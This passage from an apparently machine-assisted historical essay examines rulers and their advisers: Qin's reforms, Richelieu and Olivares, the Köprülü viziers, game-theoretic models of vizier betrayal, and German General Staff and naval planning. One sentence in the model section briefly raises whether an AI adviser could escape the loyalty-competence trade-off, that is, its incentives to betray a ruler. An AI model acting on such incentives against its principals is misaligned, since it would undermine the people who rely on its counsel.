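Geography helped Qin a great deal. Its heartland was a fertile basin with good natural defences, while Wei had possible enemies on every side and was split into two halves joined by a thin corridor. Wei reformed first and became the strongest state, but lost its lead when Qi defeated it twice. Qin had the same basin before 356 BCE, when it was losing land to Wei. This comparison is unusually close to a controlled one for ancient history, and it suggests that Qin needed both reform and good geography.

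The explanation that Qin had capable rulers is harder to dismiss, especially since one of them, King Zhaoxiang, reigned for more than fifty years. But not all of Qin's kings were impressive. Sima Qian reports that Zhaoxiang's predecessor, King Wu, died of an injury from lifting a bronze cauldron in a contest of strength. Qin kept expanding after his death, which is easier to explain if its strength lay mainly in its institutions.

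The other states could also have copied Qin, and all of them adopted some of the same measures. Hui thinks Qin pulled ahead because its reforms were more thorough and drove the nobility out of government altogether. By the time Qin was clearly the greatest danger, most of its rivals had lost too many battles to rebuild, and Qin made recovery harder by killing large numbers of defeated soldiers.

Shang Yang's strongest claim to credit is therefore for the thoroughness of the reforms and for the ranks, which Pines considers the boldest and most consequential reform. Conservative ministers opposed him at court, so he was not simply telling Xiao what everyone around him already thought. He was also much more than an adviser, since he held high office for about twenty years and commanded an army. But the programme survived his death, so it did not depend on his personal authority. Xiao might have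 found another man who knew Wei's methods, and we cannot know whether Qin would still have conquered China with milder reforms. The advice very likely made Qin much stronger than it would otherwise have been.

### Su Qin, Zhang Yi and the silk manuscript

The most famous advisers of the period advised rulers on alliances. In Sima Qian's version, Su Qin and Zhang Yi studied under the same master and then took opposite sides. Su Qin went from court to court and persuaded all six eastern states to unite against Qin in the "vertical alliance". Zhang Yi, working for Qin, persuaded them one by one to leave it and make separate agreements with Qin, known as the "horizontal alliance". If this were true, two men without armies would have changed the balance of power in China through persuasion.

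In 1973, archaeologists found a silk manuscript in a tomb at Mawangdui, near Changsha, that had been sealed in the early second century BCE, before Sima Qian wrote his history. According to *Discovery of lost eloquence*, an article on the manuscript, it contains 27 accounts of political and military strategy, only 11 of which have counterparts in Sima Qian or in the *Zhanguo ce*, the standard collection of stories about the persuaders. The other 16 include letters under Su Qin's name, which show him working in the 280s BCE as an agent of Yan, a northern state, at the court of Qi. Zhang Yi had died in about 310 BCE, so many historians now think the great contest between the two men never took place.

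The letters may be partly literary, since somebody collected them for their eloquence. Later readers admired Su Qin for uniting China against Qin, but if the letters are roughly accurate, he may have helped Qin's rise. Yan wanted revenge on Qi for an earlier invasion, and his task as Yan's agent was to lead Qi into trouble. In 284 an alliance that included both Yan and Qin crushed Qi, the only state that was still a match for Qin.

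Zhang Yi was certainly a minister of Qin, but his best-known success also reads like a good story. He is said to have offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi, then handed over only six. Hui treats it as an important turning point, because the furious king attacked Qin twice and lost badly. Chu did lose those campaigns in 312 BCE, but the exact terms of the offer are much less certain, since storytellers had good reason to embellish them.

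This is a form of survivorship bias that favours speeches over administrative records. Students of rhetoric copied out the clever speeches for centuries, while few people outside a county office would have had any use for its register of boats. The *Book of Lord Shang* is notoriously dull, and Qin's registers survived at Liye only because somebody threw them down a well.

### What happened to the advisers, and to Qin

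Shang Yang's patron, Xiao, died in 338 BCE, and within a few months the new ruler had Shang Yang killed on a charge of plotting rebellion. In the best-known story, an innkeeper refused to shelter him as he fled because his own law forbade guests without papers, but Pines considers the details of his fall too legendary to reconstruct. His enemies at court got rid of him without undoing his reforms, and the new ruler kept the stronger state those reforms had produced.

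Han Fei, a prince of the state of Han, wrote the most sophisticated work of this school, including an essay on the dangers of advising a king. The king of Qin admired his writings but imprisoned him when he came to Qin as an envoy in 233 BCE. Han Fei died of poison in prison. Sima Qian blames Li Si, a former fellow student of Han Fei's who had become one of the king's chief advisers and feared a rival.

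Li Si had come from Chu to make his career in Qin. He urged the king to conquer the remaining states quickly, before they could recover and form another alliance, and Hui credits him with the plan for the final wars, which combined invasion with generous bribes. Qin took all six states between 230 and 221 BCE, and the king became the First Emperor. When he died in 210, Li Si joined a palace eunuch, Zhao Gao, in forging an order that put a younger son on the throne. Two years later Zhao Gao had Li Si executed. Li Si's career fits the model of disloyal ministers fairly well, although he betrayed the First Emperor after the emperor's death.

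Rebellions broke out in 209, and by 206 the empire had fallen, about fifteen years after unification. The First Emperor had kept conquering land to the north and south, and had sent hundreds of thousands of unpaid labourers to build walls. Lander thinks the emperor could instead have cut taxes and labour service to win over the millions of people he had just conquered. Hui points out that obedience had come to mean hard labour, hunger and often death, so people had little to lose by rebelling.

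The advice may have contributed to this. A system that pays soldiers in rank and land works best while there are enemies to behead and territory to hand out, and conquest used up both. The *Book of Lord Shang* looks ahead to ruling a united China, but its advice on defeating rival states is much more confident than its advice on what to do with their people afterwards.

The next dynasty, the Han, kept Qin's centralised system but ran it more cheaply. It set a fixed annual tax on each field, which brought in less for the central government but left something for local elites, who now had a reason to support the empire. The dynasty lasted about four centuries. Its founder, Liu Bang, had been a minor official in one of Qin's own counties. According to Sima Qian, he was escorting convicts to work on the First Emperor's tomb when so many ran away that he released the rest and became an outlaw.

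## Richelieu, Olivares and the Köprülü viziers: ministers who governed for monarchs

Seventeenth-century chief ministers did much the same mix of jobs as Shang Yang but left far more written records. Two of them, Cardinal Richelieu in France and the Count-Duke of Olivares in Spain, offer a closer comparison than historians usually get. They were almost the same age, had similar ideas, and ran neighbouring monarchies for nearly twenty years, much of which they spent fighting each other. Richelieu died in office in December 1642, and Olivares lost office about six weeks later. "One died in triumph; the other retired in defeat," writes Adams (1985) in *Richelieu and Olivares*. If Richelieu gave his king much better advice than Olivares gave his, this comparison should show it.

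### Two similar careers

The historian J. H. Elliott, in *Richelieu y Olivares*, the Spanish edition of his book on the pair, finds them remarkably alike. Both were third sons of noblemen who served the crown. Olivares was studying for the Church until his brother died and left him the family title, and Richelieu was training as a soldier until his brother became a monk and left him the family bishopric. The royal marriages of 1615 between France and Spain gave Olivares an opening in the household of the future Philip IV, and Richelieu one in that of Marie de Médicis, mother of Louis XIII. Both men had headaches and insomnia, longed to command armies, and threatened to resign when things went badly.

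They had also read the same books, and both owned the works of Justus Lipsius, a Flemish scholar who drew lessons in discipline and thrift from the Roman historian Tacitus. Yet neither thought a minister could govern from a book. Olivares held that the first rule of politics was to watch for the unexpected. Richelieu wrote in his *Political Testament* that people who rule by maxims from books ruin kingdoms, because times, places and people change. He also distrusted excessive cleverness, and Rehman quotes him comparing overly subtle negotiators to people who break a needle by trying to make its point too fine.

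Each man wanted a stronger monarchy at home and more respect for it abroad. A London Review of Books review of Elliott's later biography of Olivares sums up the minister's programme as "reform and reputation". Olivares attacked bribery and luxury, and replaced the cartwheel ruff with a plain collar. He also wanted to turn Philip's territories, which the king ruled under different titles and with different powers, into one strong state. His best-known plan, the Union of Arms, would have made each territory supply a fixed number of soldiers for the common defence. Castile had been paying for most of the empire's wars, so the advice was sensible in principle.

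War ruined these plans for reform, as it ruined Richelieu's. According to *Masters or Servants*, a review of Elliott's comparison in the London Review of Books, both men foresaw the harm war would do, Olivares especially, and kept saying they wanted peace. But peace never came, because both wanted to make it from a position of strength.

Elliott does give Richelieu one advantage, administrative experience. Richelieu had run a poor diocese with a large Protestant minority for eight years and then served five months as a secretary of state, while Olivares seems to have had no such experience before he reached court. This may have made Richelieu the better judge of what a plan would take to carry out, but it can hardly explain the whole difference in their reputations.

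### Resources, revolts and luck

Elliott mainly argues that France and Spain were more evenly matched than later generations assumed. France had roughly twice as many people, living in one block of territory, while Philip IV had to defend Flanders, Milan, Naples and the Atlantic routes that brought his silver. But French nobles rebelled readily, often with foreign help, and Spain encouraged a Protestant revolt in 1625 that upset Richelieu's diplomacy.

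In 1636, the year after France declared war on Spain, a Habsburg army took the town of Corbie. Treasure notes in *The Spanish Sickness* that this nearly forced the evacuation of Paris. Richelieu came close to collapse, and Elliott credits Father Joseph, Richelieu's friend and confessor, with restoring his nerve. If Richelieu had died that autumn, people would probably remember him as the minister who led France into war with the strongest power in Europe and brought its army to within a few days' march of the capital.

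The clearest case of bad counsel in Olivares's career came in 1640, after Catalonia rose against the royal troops quartered there. He ordered the Portuguese nobility to join the army that was going to suppress the Catalans, partly to prevent a revolt in Portugal by removing its obvious leader, the Duke of Braganza. A passage on the history blog Far Outliers (2012) explains that this backfired because the plotters now had to act before Braganza left. They did so on 1 December, and Braganza became king. Richelieu is believed to have sent the plotters money.

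Richelieu's enemies were also formidable. *The End of Richelieu* (Gregory 2012), a study of his last six years, describes noble conspirators coming close to toppling him more than once. In 1637 they won major concessions just by threatening rebellion. In July 1641 the Count of Soissons, a cousin of the king, defeated the royal army at La Marfée with Habsburg help. But Soissons died at the moment of victory, a stroke of luck for which Richelieu could claim no credit. According to one story, Soissons accidentally shot himself while lifting his visor with a loaded pistol.

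The rebels' aims differed, and this mattered more than either minister's skill. Gregory argues that the French nobles opposed government by a single first minister, not the state itself. Louis XIII could have satisfied most of them by dismissing Richelieu. The Portuguese wanted a different king, and the Catalans went over to Louis, so Philip got neither back by dismissing Olivares.

Much of the French success also came after Richelieu. Gregory describes his legacy as a "highly volatile political situation", with success in the war still a long way off. His successor, Cardinal Mazarin, survived a civil war before making peace with Spain in 1659 on terms that favoured France. An article in The New York Review of Books observes that history usually holds individuals responsible for the failure of an empire, even though that failure may be inevitable. The London Review of Books reports that Elliott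 considers Olivares partly to blame, because he was too impetuous and long years of power had coarsened him, but that the war also left him with fewer and fewer choices. Richelieu was probably the more skilful minister, but by much less than their reputations suggest.

### The Day of the Dupes

Richelieu did have to keep Louis's trust for eighteen years, and that took more skill. By this time kings needed first ministers because the paperwork had become too much for one man. The London Review of Books suggests two further reasons: a king could disown a minister, and subjects who hated the minister might spare the king. A minister kept for these reasons had little security.

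In 1630 Louis had to choose between making peace with Spain and keeping Pinerolo, a fortress Richelieu's army had just taken that opened a route from France into Italy. Michel de Marillac, the keeper of the seals, wanted peace and reform at home, and Marie de Médicis, Richelieu's former patron, supported him. Richelieu wanted to keep the fortress. In a memorandum that April, he told the king that choosing war would mean giving up all thought of rest, savings and reform within the kingdom. Louis kept Pinerolo. The memorandum is one of the clearest examples of strategic counsel from the period, because it is dated and Richelieu used it to spell out the sacrifices his preferred policy required while leaving the decision to the king.

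In September Louis nearly died of an illness at Lyon, and his mother, Marie, pressed him to dismiss Richelieu. On 10 November she was alone with him behind locked doors in her Paris palace when Richelieu came in through a chapel door that someone had forgotten to bolt. She screamed at Richelieu, he knelt and wept, and Louis left without defending him. Courtiers hurried to congratulate Marie, but Louis went to his hunting lodge at Versailles, sent for Richelieu and told him to stay on. The day became known as the Day of the Dupes, after those courtiers. Marillac went to prison, and the following year Marie fled to the Spanish Netherlands.

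Most of the scene comes from memoirs, and the detail of the unbolted door may be embellished. Louis had simpler reasons to keep Richelieu than the story suggests. He had already chosen Richelieu's policy, and dismissing him would have meant abandoning it. Louis also had reason to resent Marie, who had kept power from him in his youth and had since twice supported revolts against him.

Richelieu worked hard to keep this advantage. He set out the arguments and left the king to decide, even when he knew what he wanted the decision to be, and he filled the council and the royal household with his own clients. Elliott thinks his threats to resign came partly from exhaustion and partly from calculation. Marie said he wept whenever he wanted to. Even so, he nearly lost the king again in 1642 to the Marquis of Cinq-Mars, a young favourite he had placed at Louis's side. Cinq-Mars plotted against him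 with the king's brother, Gaston of Orléans, and signed a secret treaty with Spain. Richelieu obtained a copy of the treaty and had it shown to Louis, who had Cinq-Mars executed.

The memorandum of 1630 was advice, and it may have tipped the king's decision, though Louis had led an army into Italy the year before and plainly liked war. After the Day of the Dupes, Richelieu's advice is much harder to separate from his power. He controlled the council, held fortresses, censored the press and appointed the men who collected the taxes. An adviser with the same judgement and none of these powers could have written the memorandum, but he could not have kept France in the war for the next twelve years.

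### The Köprülü viziers

Before taking office, Köprülü Mehmed Pasha asked for a guarantee of the royal support that Richelieu had to keep winning. In 1656 the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed IV, was fourteen, and his mother, Turhan Sultan, was regent. The Venetians had destroyed the Ottoman fleet and were blocking the Dardanelles, which drove up food prices in Istanbul. Earlier that year, mutinous soldiers had forced the palace to hand over officials, whom they killed and hung from a plane tree. Turhan offered the post of grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, to Köprülü, an elderly provincial governor with an unremarkable career.

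According to the Ottoman chronicler Naima, Köprülü Mehmed Pasha accepted the post of grand vizier in 1656 on four conditions. The sultan would approve whatever he proposed, he alone would make appointments and dismissals, no other minister or favourite would interfere, and the sultan would not listen to slander against him. Naima wrote about forty years later for another grand vizier of the Köprülü family, so the real bargain may have been less tidy. All four conditions were meant to give the vizier freedom to act, not to improve the advice the sultan received.

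Köprülü used it ruthlessly. He banished the leaders of a puritan movement that was threatening violence in the capital, and executed very large numbers of soldiers and officials. In July 1657 his forces broke the Venetian blockade, helped by a shot that blew up the enemy commander's flagship, and then recovered the islands of Tenedos and Lemnos. When a group of governors in Anatolia rebelled and demanded his execution, the sultan kept his promise and stood by him. The vizier's men invited the rebel leaders to Aleppo for talks in 1659 and killed them there.

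Köprülü Mehmed died in 1661, and his son Fazıl Ahmed succeeded him as grand vizier at 26. Fazıl Ahmed had trained as a religious scholar and killed far fewer people than his father. He lost a major battle to the Habsburgs in 1664 but still got a favourable peace, completed the conquest of Crete in 1669, and took territory from Poland. Both men succeeded with the same powers but very different temperaments, which suggests that undivided authority did more for the empire than the father's terror.

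The next grand vizier, Kara Mustafa, had the same authority. He had grown up in the Köprülü household and married into the family. In 1683 he took a huge army to Vienna and besieged it for two months, but did not fortify the hills above the city. On 12 September a relief army under King John Sobieski of Poland came down from those hills and routed his army. Ottoman writers later claimed that the sultan had approved only an attack on fortresses nearer the border, and that Kara Mustafa had changed the target himself. They may be right, though after the defeat everyone at court had a motive for saying so. The sultan had Kara Mustafa strangled at Belgrade on 25 December.

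Kara Mustafa failed partly because he ignored his own officers' warnings about Vienna. He could ignore them because as grand vizier he answered only to the sultan, who was several weeks' march away. The bargain of 1656 had silenced the grand vizier's rivals, some of whom might have objected to a bad plan.

The only strategic advice that tradition attributes to Köprülü Mehmed comes from his deathbed, where he supposedly told Mehmed IV to ignore the advice of women, let no subject grow too rich, keep the treasury full, and keep himself and the army constantly on the move. Köprülü owed his own appointment to the judgement of the sultan's mother. The sultan did spend much of his life on horseback, but usually to hunt rather than to campaign.

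### A model of dictators and their viziers

All these rulers took a risk in hiring an able man. Egorov and Sonin's original model predicts that weak rulers will refuse that risk. In the model, a dictator chooses how competent a vizier to hire, and an enemy, who may be strong or weak, then tries to bribe the vizier. If the vizier betrays the dictator to a strong enemy, the dictator falls and the vizier collects his reward. If the enemy is weak, the plot fails and the dictator punishes the vizier. A competent vizier is better at telling strong enemies from weak ones, which makes him valuable to the dictator but also lets him know when treason is safe.

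In a simplified example with invented numbers, a loyal vizier earns 10, one enemy in four is strong, and a plot succeeds only if the enemy is strong. A failed plotter gets nothing. A vizier who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones has a one-in-four chance of collecting a bribe, so the bribe must be at least 40 for treason to be worth as much as his wage. A vizier who can tell them apart refuses the weak enemies and will accept anything above 10 from a strong one. A strong enemy with 15 to spend could therefore bribe the second vizier but not the first.

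The same authors give a general formula in a later version of the model, Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*. The vizier sees a signal of whether the ruler is vulnerable, and betrayal means telling a vulnerable ruler that he is safe. The smallest reward that can tempt a vizier who has seen signs of danger is

w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / qθ] × (w + π)

Here w is the wage for loyalty, π is the punishment for a failed betrayal, q is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, and θ is how often the vizier reads the situation correctly. With a wage of 10 and one chance in four of vulnerability, it gives these bribes:

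| How often the vizier is right | Bribe needed, no punishment | Bribe needed, punishment of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 40 | 100 |
| 75% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 13 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, threats work very well on a vizier who has to guess whether a plot will succeed, but not at all on one who knows, because the vizier who knows never joins a plot that fails.

A ruler may still hire a competent vizier, despite the greater risk of betrayal, because he raises fewer false alarms. Suppose an enemy appears on sixteen occasions, four of them dangerous, and half of the enemies can offer a bribe of 15. With no punishment, a perfect vizier betrays the ruler on two of the four dangerous occasions and warns him on the other two. A vizier who is right three times in four would only accept a bribe larger than 15, so he stays loyal, but he misses one of the four dangers. The ruler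 therefore falls twice in sixteen occasions with the perfect vizier and once with the mediocre one. However, the mediocre vizier also raises three false alarms, so his ruler takes expensive precautions six times, compared with twice for the perfect vizier's ruler.

The choice depends on how bad losing power would be for the ruler. In this example, he should prefer the mediocre vizier if it would be worse than four rounds of precautions. A ruler who expects a comfortable exile may accept the risk of an expert, but one who expects execution probably won't. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, Sonin gives the example of Hitler, who replaced professional commanders with old Nazi Party colleagues near the end of the war.

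### Repression and bad decisions

The 2026 paper covers a ruler's whole reign. A ruler who executes his defeated rivals faces fewer challenges in the next period, but he gains a reputation that he can't undo. Whoever overthrows him will expect him to kill again if he returns to power, and so has good reason to kill him first. Because this makes defeat much worse for him, he chooses loyal but less able advisers, who are more likely to let him make a fatal mistake.

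In the model, some autocracies avoid this. If everyone expects losers to survive, a ruler has less to fear and can hire better people. Egorov and Sonin point out that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the office more than once. But there is always an equilibrium in which every winner kills the loser, because nobody gains by being merciful if he expects no mercy himself.

A council gives a ruler a little protection against disloyal advisers. If a plot needs two advisers to lie, each has to worry that the other will tell the truth. Both are then harder to bribe, so the ruler can more safely appoint abler men. Louis XIII had something like this until November 1630, with Marillac and Richelieu arguing in front of him, but on the Day of the Dupes he sided with Richelieu and dismissed Marillac.

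The paper's historical evidence is weaker than its logic. It lists disastrous decisions by autocrats, including Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, and blames them on advisers who didn't warn their ruler. But these cases were chosen with hindsight, and the paper concedes that each decision could have been justified beforehand. A fair test would also count repressive rulers who had mediocre advisers but made no great mistake.

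### When the vizier is the threat

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the vizier can betray the ruler to a rival but can't take the throne himself. Zhaotian Luo, Spencer Pantoja and Scott Gehlbach study a ruler whose right-hand man might replace him. According to the abstract of their theory in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), a competent agent brings the ruler more income but is also more dangerous. He is more likely to succeed in a coup, and he has more to gain from one because he would be better at holding on to power afterwards.

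The ruler and his agent also have no court to enforce their bargain. In an earlier version of the model, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025), the threat of a coup enforces it instead. The ruler pays what he promised because the agent may otherwise try to overthrow him. Economists call this a relational contract, an agreement that holds only because both sides want it to continue.

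Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* identifies three patterns, each named after historical figures. An incompetent ruler with a very lucrative office may govern without any deputy, as Idi Amin did in Uganda, because he could not be confident of winning a fight with one. Most rulers choose a deputy of middling ability, like Stalin's lieutenant Vyacheslav Molotov, who was useful but less able than Trotsky. A very able ruler can risk a very able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk could with İsmet İnönü. This last pattern differs from the usual advice to fear clever subordinates.

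### How well do the models fit?

Richelieu fits the first model quite well, even though he was extremely able, served a king with many enemies, and never betrayed him. The model fits because nobody would have paid him to betray the king. Until Louis XIII had a son in 1638, the heir to the throne was his brother Gaston, who spent years trying to destroy Richelieu. If the king fell, Richelieu would probably fall with him. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) treats a subordinate's prospects under a new ruler as central to the trade-off. An AI adviser's prospects would also help determine whether it could escape the trade-off.

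Unlike the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model, Louis could see how friendly his vizier was with the opposition. Marie's fury on the Day of the Dupes showed him that Richelieu had no other protector, which was better proof of loyalty than an oath. The same reasoning explains why he believed Richelieu about Cinq-Mars. The plot was aimed at the minister at least as much as the king, so in this case Richelieu's private interest coincided with his duty to report it.

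The relational theory explains a different part of his career. A cardinal with no royal blood could not make himself king, so Louis could safely employ a man cleverer than himself. But because Richelieu could not threaten a coup, he had no way to hold the king to his word. He seems to have tried to make himself hard to dismiss by acquiring fortresses and clients and marrying his relatives into the high nobility. His loyalty also had limits. Gregory finds that after 1638, with the king's health failing, Richelieu and his ally the Prince of Condé were manoeuvring to control the coming regency and sideline the queen, Anne of Austria.

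The Köprülüs are harder to explain with the models, which predict that a ruler as extremely weak as Mehmed IV was in 1656 would get a mediocre minister. Turhan may have thought she was appointing one. Köprülü was old, had little following in the capital, and had done nothing to suggest how he would use absolute power. In any case, no vizier could become sultan, because only male descendants of Osman, the dynasty's founder, could rule.

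However, a vizier's family could help choose which descendant became sultan. After its defeat at Vienna, the empire lost Buda and most of Hungary, and in 1687 the defeated army mutinied and marched on Istanbul. That November, the leading men of the capital deposed Mehmed IV in favour of his brother Süleyman. Köprülü Mehmed's younger son, Fazıl Mustafa, helped arrange the change, and two years later the new sultan made him grand vizier.

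## The Prussian General Staff and the security councils that followed

The Ottomans were lucky that Köprülü Mehmed had an able son, since nothing in his bargain with the sultan guaranteed a good successor. Nineteenth-century Prussia tried to rely less on luck by training military advisers in groups, testing them against one another and keeping their plans on file, so that an army could get good advice even from officers of ordinary talent.

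After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, Gerhard von Scharnhorst led its rebuilding. He couldn't stop the king from giving commands to well-born or elderly officers, so he attached a trained staff officer to each commander. Fandom's *German General Staff* quotes his aim as being to "support incompetent Generals". The most famous pair was Field Marshal Blücher, popular and erratic, and his chief of staff Gneisenau, who did much of the planning for the campaigns that helped defeat Napoleon.

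### Examinations, games and timetables

Officers competed by examination for places at the War Academy in Berlin, and only its graduates could join the General Staff. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the staff from 1857 to 1888, took about a dozen of the best graduates each year on probation. The central staff in Berlin stayed small, with sixty officers according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Other staff officers served with commanders in the field, and staff officers returned to ordinary regiments from time to time, taking their methods with them.

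One method was the war game, which Schuurman (2019) describes in *A Game of Contexts*. Two teams sat in separate rooms with a map and sent written orders to an umpire, who told each team only what it could have known. In the early version, the umpire rolled dice and looked up the losses in tables. The tables ignored what losses do to morale, so three platoons could cross an open field under fire, lose a third of their men, and still have a good chance of beating two platoons in a strong position. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, published a version with no dice or tables. The umpire decided what happened, but had to defend his decisions in the discussion afterwards.

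Verdy borrowed this idea from staff rides, in which officers travelled over real country and commanded imaginary troops. Other exercises were based on past campaigns, including Prussia's own. In 1868 Moltke wrote a memorandum on the lessons of the war he had just won against Austria.

This practice supported a style of command that the Germans later called mission tactics. A superior told an officer what to achieve and let him decide how, even if that meant disobeying an outdated order. This works only if officers reason in similar ways, which they learned to do through war games and staff rides.

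The staff's most valuable work was probably on the railways. Moltke moved money from fortresses to railways, and his officers drew up timetables for bringing each corps to the frontier. He also stationed each battalion permanently in one district, so that its reservists lived nearby.

### How much did the staff contribute in 1866 and 1870?

Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and led the German states to victory over France in 1870-71. The Strategy Bridge's *The Roots of Modern Military Education* credits the education of staff officers for the army's ability to out-mobilise, outmanoeuvre and outfight the French. The evidence is strong for mobilisation but weaker for manoeuvre and fighting.

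In 1866 Prussia and Austria brought armies of roughly equal size to their main battle, at Königgrätz. Prussia had used five railway lines to reach the frontier and Austria had one, so Austria lost much of the advantage of having begun to mobilise first. But the Prussian infantry also had breech-loading rifles, which they could reload lying down and several times faster than the Austrians could reload their muzzle-loaders. The Austrians added to this disadvantage by attacking with bayonets in dense columns. Moltke's plan to bring separate armies together on the battlefield nearly failed when one of them did not arrive until the afternoon.

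The comparison with 1870 is useful because this time the enemy had the better rifle. The French Chassepot had about twice the range of the Prussian weapon, although the Germans had much better artillery. By early August the Germans also had more than 450,000 men near the border, against fewer than 300,000 French. Conscription and alliances with the south German states provided the men, but the staff got them there on time. In France, some reservists had to cross to Algeria to collect their equipment before going to the front, and one general telegraphed from Belfort that he couldn't find his brigade.

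Once the fighting started, the staff had less control. Subordinate commanders attacked without orders, and Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of staff, was shocked when he studied what they had done. At Gravelotte in August 1870 the Germans lost about 20,000 men to the French 12,000. The Germans won the campaign largely because Marshal Bazaine then withdrew into the fortress of Metz, and a second French army marched into a trap at Sedan while trying to rescue him.

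From June 1866 Moltke could send orders to the armies in the king's name, so he was more than an adviser. The victories are therefore good evidence for the staff as an organisation that planned and ran a war, but weaker evidence for the value of its advice alone. War games deserve less of the credit than their later reputation suggests. Schuurman reports that one regiment gave up its game after an evening ended in a drunken brawl, and that by 1846 the original set was no longer on sale. Much of the enthusiasm for war games followed the victories. A bibliography he cites lists no German publications on them in the 1850s, 11 in the 1860s and 31 in the 1870s.

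Lone Sentry's *WW2 German Tactical Doctrine* lists France, Britain, the United States and Japan among the countries that modelled their general staffs on Germany's. Japan created its staff in 1878, and Jakob Meckel, a leading designer of Prussian war games, advised the country from 1885. France opened a new staff college within a decade of its defeat. The United States and Britain did not create general staffs until the early twentieth century. An American officer, Farrand Sayre, recommended the version of the war game without dice because "we have less patience than the Germans". By 1914 every great power had a general staff, and Germany had lost most of the advantage of being first.

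### The war plan of 1914

The German staff was still very good at its work in 1914. The German and Russian staffs had both war-gamed an invasion of East Prussia and reached similar conclusions, but only the Germans acted on them. Schuurman notes that historians partly credit this preparation for the German victory at Tannenberg that August.

The main plan was much worse. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, so it would send most of its army through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then turn east before Russia was ready. Schlieffen had set out the idea in a memorandum of 1905-6, in which he used divisions that did not exist and admitted that Germany might be too weak for the task. Historians dispute how closely the plan of 1914 followed his memorandum.

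The plan also took for granted the political decision to invade Belgium, which nobody had properly examined even though it was the action most likely to bring Britain into the war. When Schlieffen consulted the Foreign Office about the invasion in 1900, its most influential official replied that diplomacy would have to adapt if the chief of staff thought it necessary.

On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France neutral, and he told Moltke's nephew, now chief of staff, to send the whole army against Russia. The younger Moltke said this was impossible. The year before, the staff had stopped updating its plan for a full deployment in the east, and without timetables the army would arrive in disorder. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, but the staff had already left the Kaiser with only one workable plan for war.

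The German armies marched through Belgium roughly as planned, but better timetables could not have kept Britain neutral or slowed Russia's mobilization. Britain declared war, and the French and British stopped the German advance at the Marne in September 1914.

### The Holtzendorff memorandum

By the end of 1916 Germany was losing a war of attrition. Its submarines were already sinking merchant ships, but mostly under rules that required them first to surface, stop the ship and see to the safety of its crew. As a way out, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the naval staff, proposed sinking every ship near Britain without warning. He knew this would probably bring the United States into the war.

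Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* describes the group of civilian experts who wrote Holtzendorff's case, among them a banker, an economics professor and two grain merchants. Holtzendorff sent it to Field Marshal Hindenburg, the head of the army, on 22 December 1916, with a letter that the US Navy's history website reprints under the title *Chief of the Admiralty Staff Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff*.

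The letter starts with a British merchant fleet of about 20 million tons and subtracts the ships that the armed forces, Britain's allies, the coastal trade and the repair yards were using. It then checks the remainder against port statistics and adds foreign ships. The result is that some 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, about 3 million of them neutral. The rest of the calculation is simple:

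| Over five months | Unrestricted campaign | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 3.0 million tons (600,000 a month) | 2.0 million tons (400,000 a month) |
| Neutral ships frightened away | 1.2 million tons (two-fifths) | none |
| Total loss | 4.2 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
| Share of 10.75 million tons | 39% | about 18% |

Holtzendorff concluded that Britain would have to ask for peace within five months, before the harvest of 1917. He thought American troops would not matter, because there would be no ships to carry them.

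The table shows that much of the case was guesswork. Holtzendorff expected Britain to lose an extra 2.2 million tons of shipping if Germany abandoned the rules, and more than half of that figure came from an estimate of how easily neutral shipowners would be frightened off. He made no calculation to show that losing 39 per cent of its shipping would force Britain to surrender. He just asserted that Britain could not bear such a loss, partly because its people lacked the discipline for rationing.

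Karl Helfferich, the deputy chancellor and a former treasury secretary, saw this at the time. His memoir, which John Allen Gay reprints in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (2026), quotes a telegram he wrote overnight on 8 January 1917. He argued in it that nobody could show what percentage would make Britain give in. He also calculated that if Americans ate a tenth less grain, they would free 1.7 million tons, enough to feed Britain for three months. The United States might well do so as an ally, and the campaign could then leave Britain with more bread. A memoir by a man who turned out to be right deserves some suspicion, but Herwig also finds Helfferich's earlier criticisms in the official record.

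The telegram made no difference. According to the German parliamentary inquiry of 1920, which Gay also reprints, the military leaders had agreed on 8 January to replace the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, if he would not cooperate. When Bethmann Hollweg reached headquarters at Pless the next day, an admiral told him the Kaiser had already decided. He gave way, and the campaign began on 1 February.

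The submarines sank as much shipping as Holtzendorff had promised. They averaged about 630,000 tons a month for the first four months and 506,000 for the next two, or almost exactly 3 million tons in the first five months. In April the head of the Royal Navy told an American admiral that the Germans would win unless Britain could stop the losses. But Britain was still fighting in August.

Herwig gives several reasons. Britain needed only about four ships to carry its daily grain, and the government could put grain ahead of other cargo. Bakers saved about thirteen weeks' supply by mixing other flours with wheat, and farmers ploughed up grassland. From the summer of 1917, warships escorted merchant ships in convoys, which Holtzendorff's experts had dismissed as easy targets.

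The United States declared war on 6 April. By the summer of 1918 its soldiers were landing in France at a rate of 10,000 a day. Almost half of the soldiers the US Navy escorted crossed in German ships that had been lying in American ports. Holtzendorff had expected the ships' crews to disable them.

The advice clearly changed what Germany did, since the chancellor had resisted this step for much of the previous year. It also very probably left Germany worse off than waiting would have. Russia's monarchy collapsed in March 1917, and Britain was running short of the dollars it needed to buy American supplies. Germany might still have lost without the campaign, but it would have had a better chance of a negotiated peace while the United States stayed neutral.

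The memorandum succeeded at court partly because it was precise. Herwig points out that even its opponents argued mainly over tonnage, coal and wheat, which the navy's experts knew best. The most important question was how a government and its people would respond to hunger, and a grain merchant had no special knowledge of that.

### Councils that inform the ruler, and rulers who avoid them

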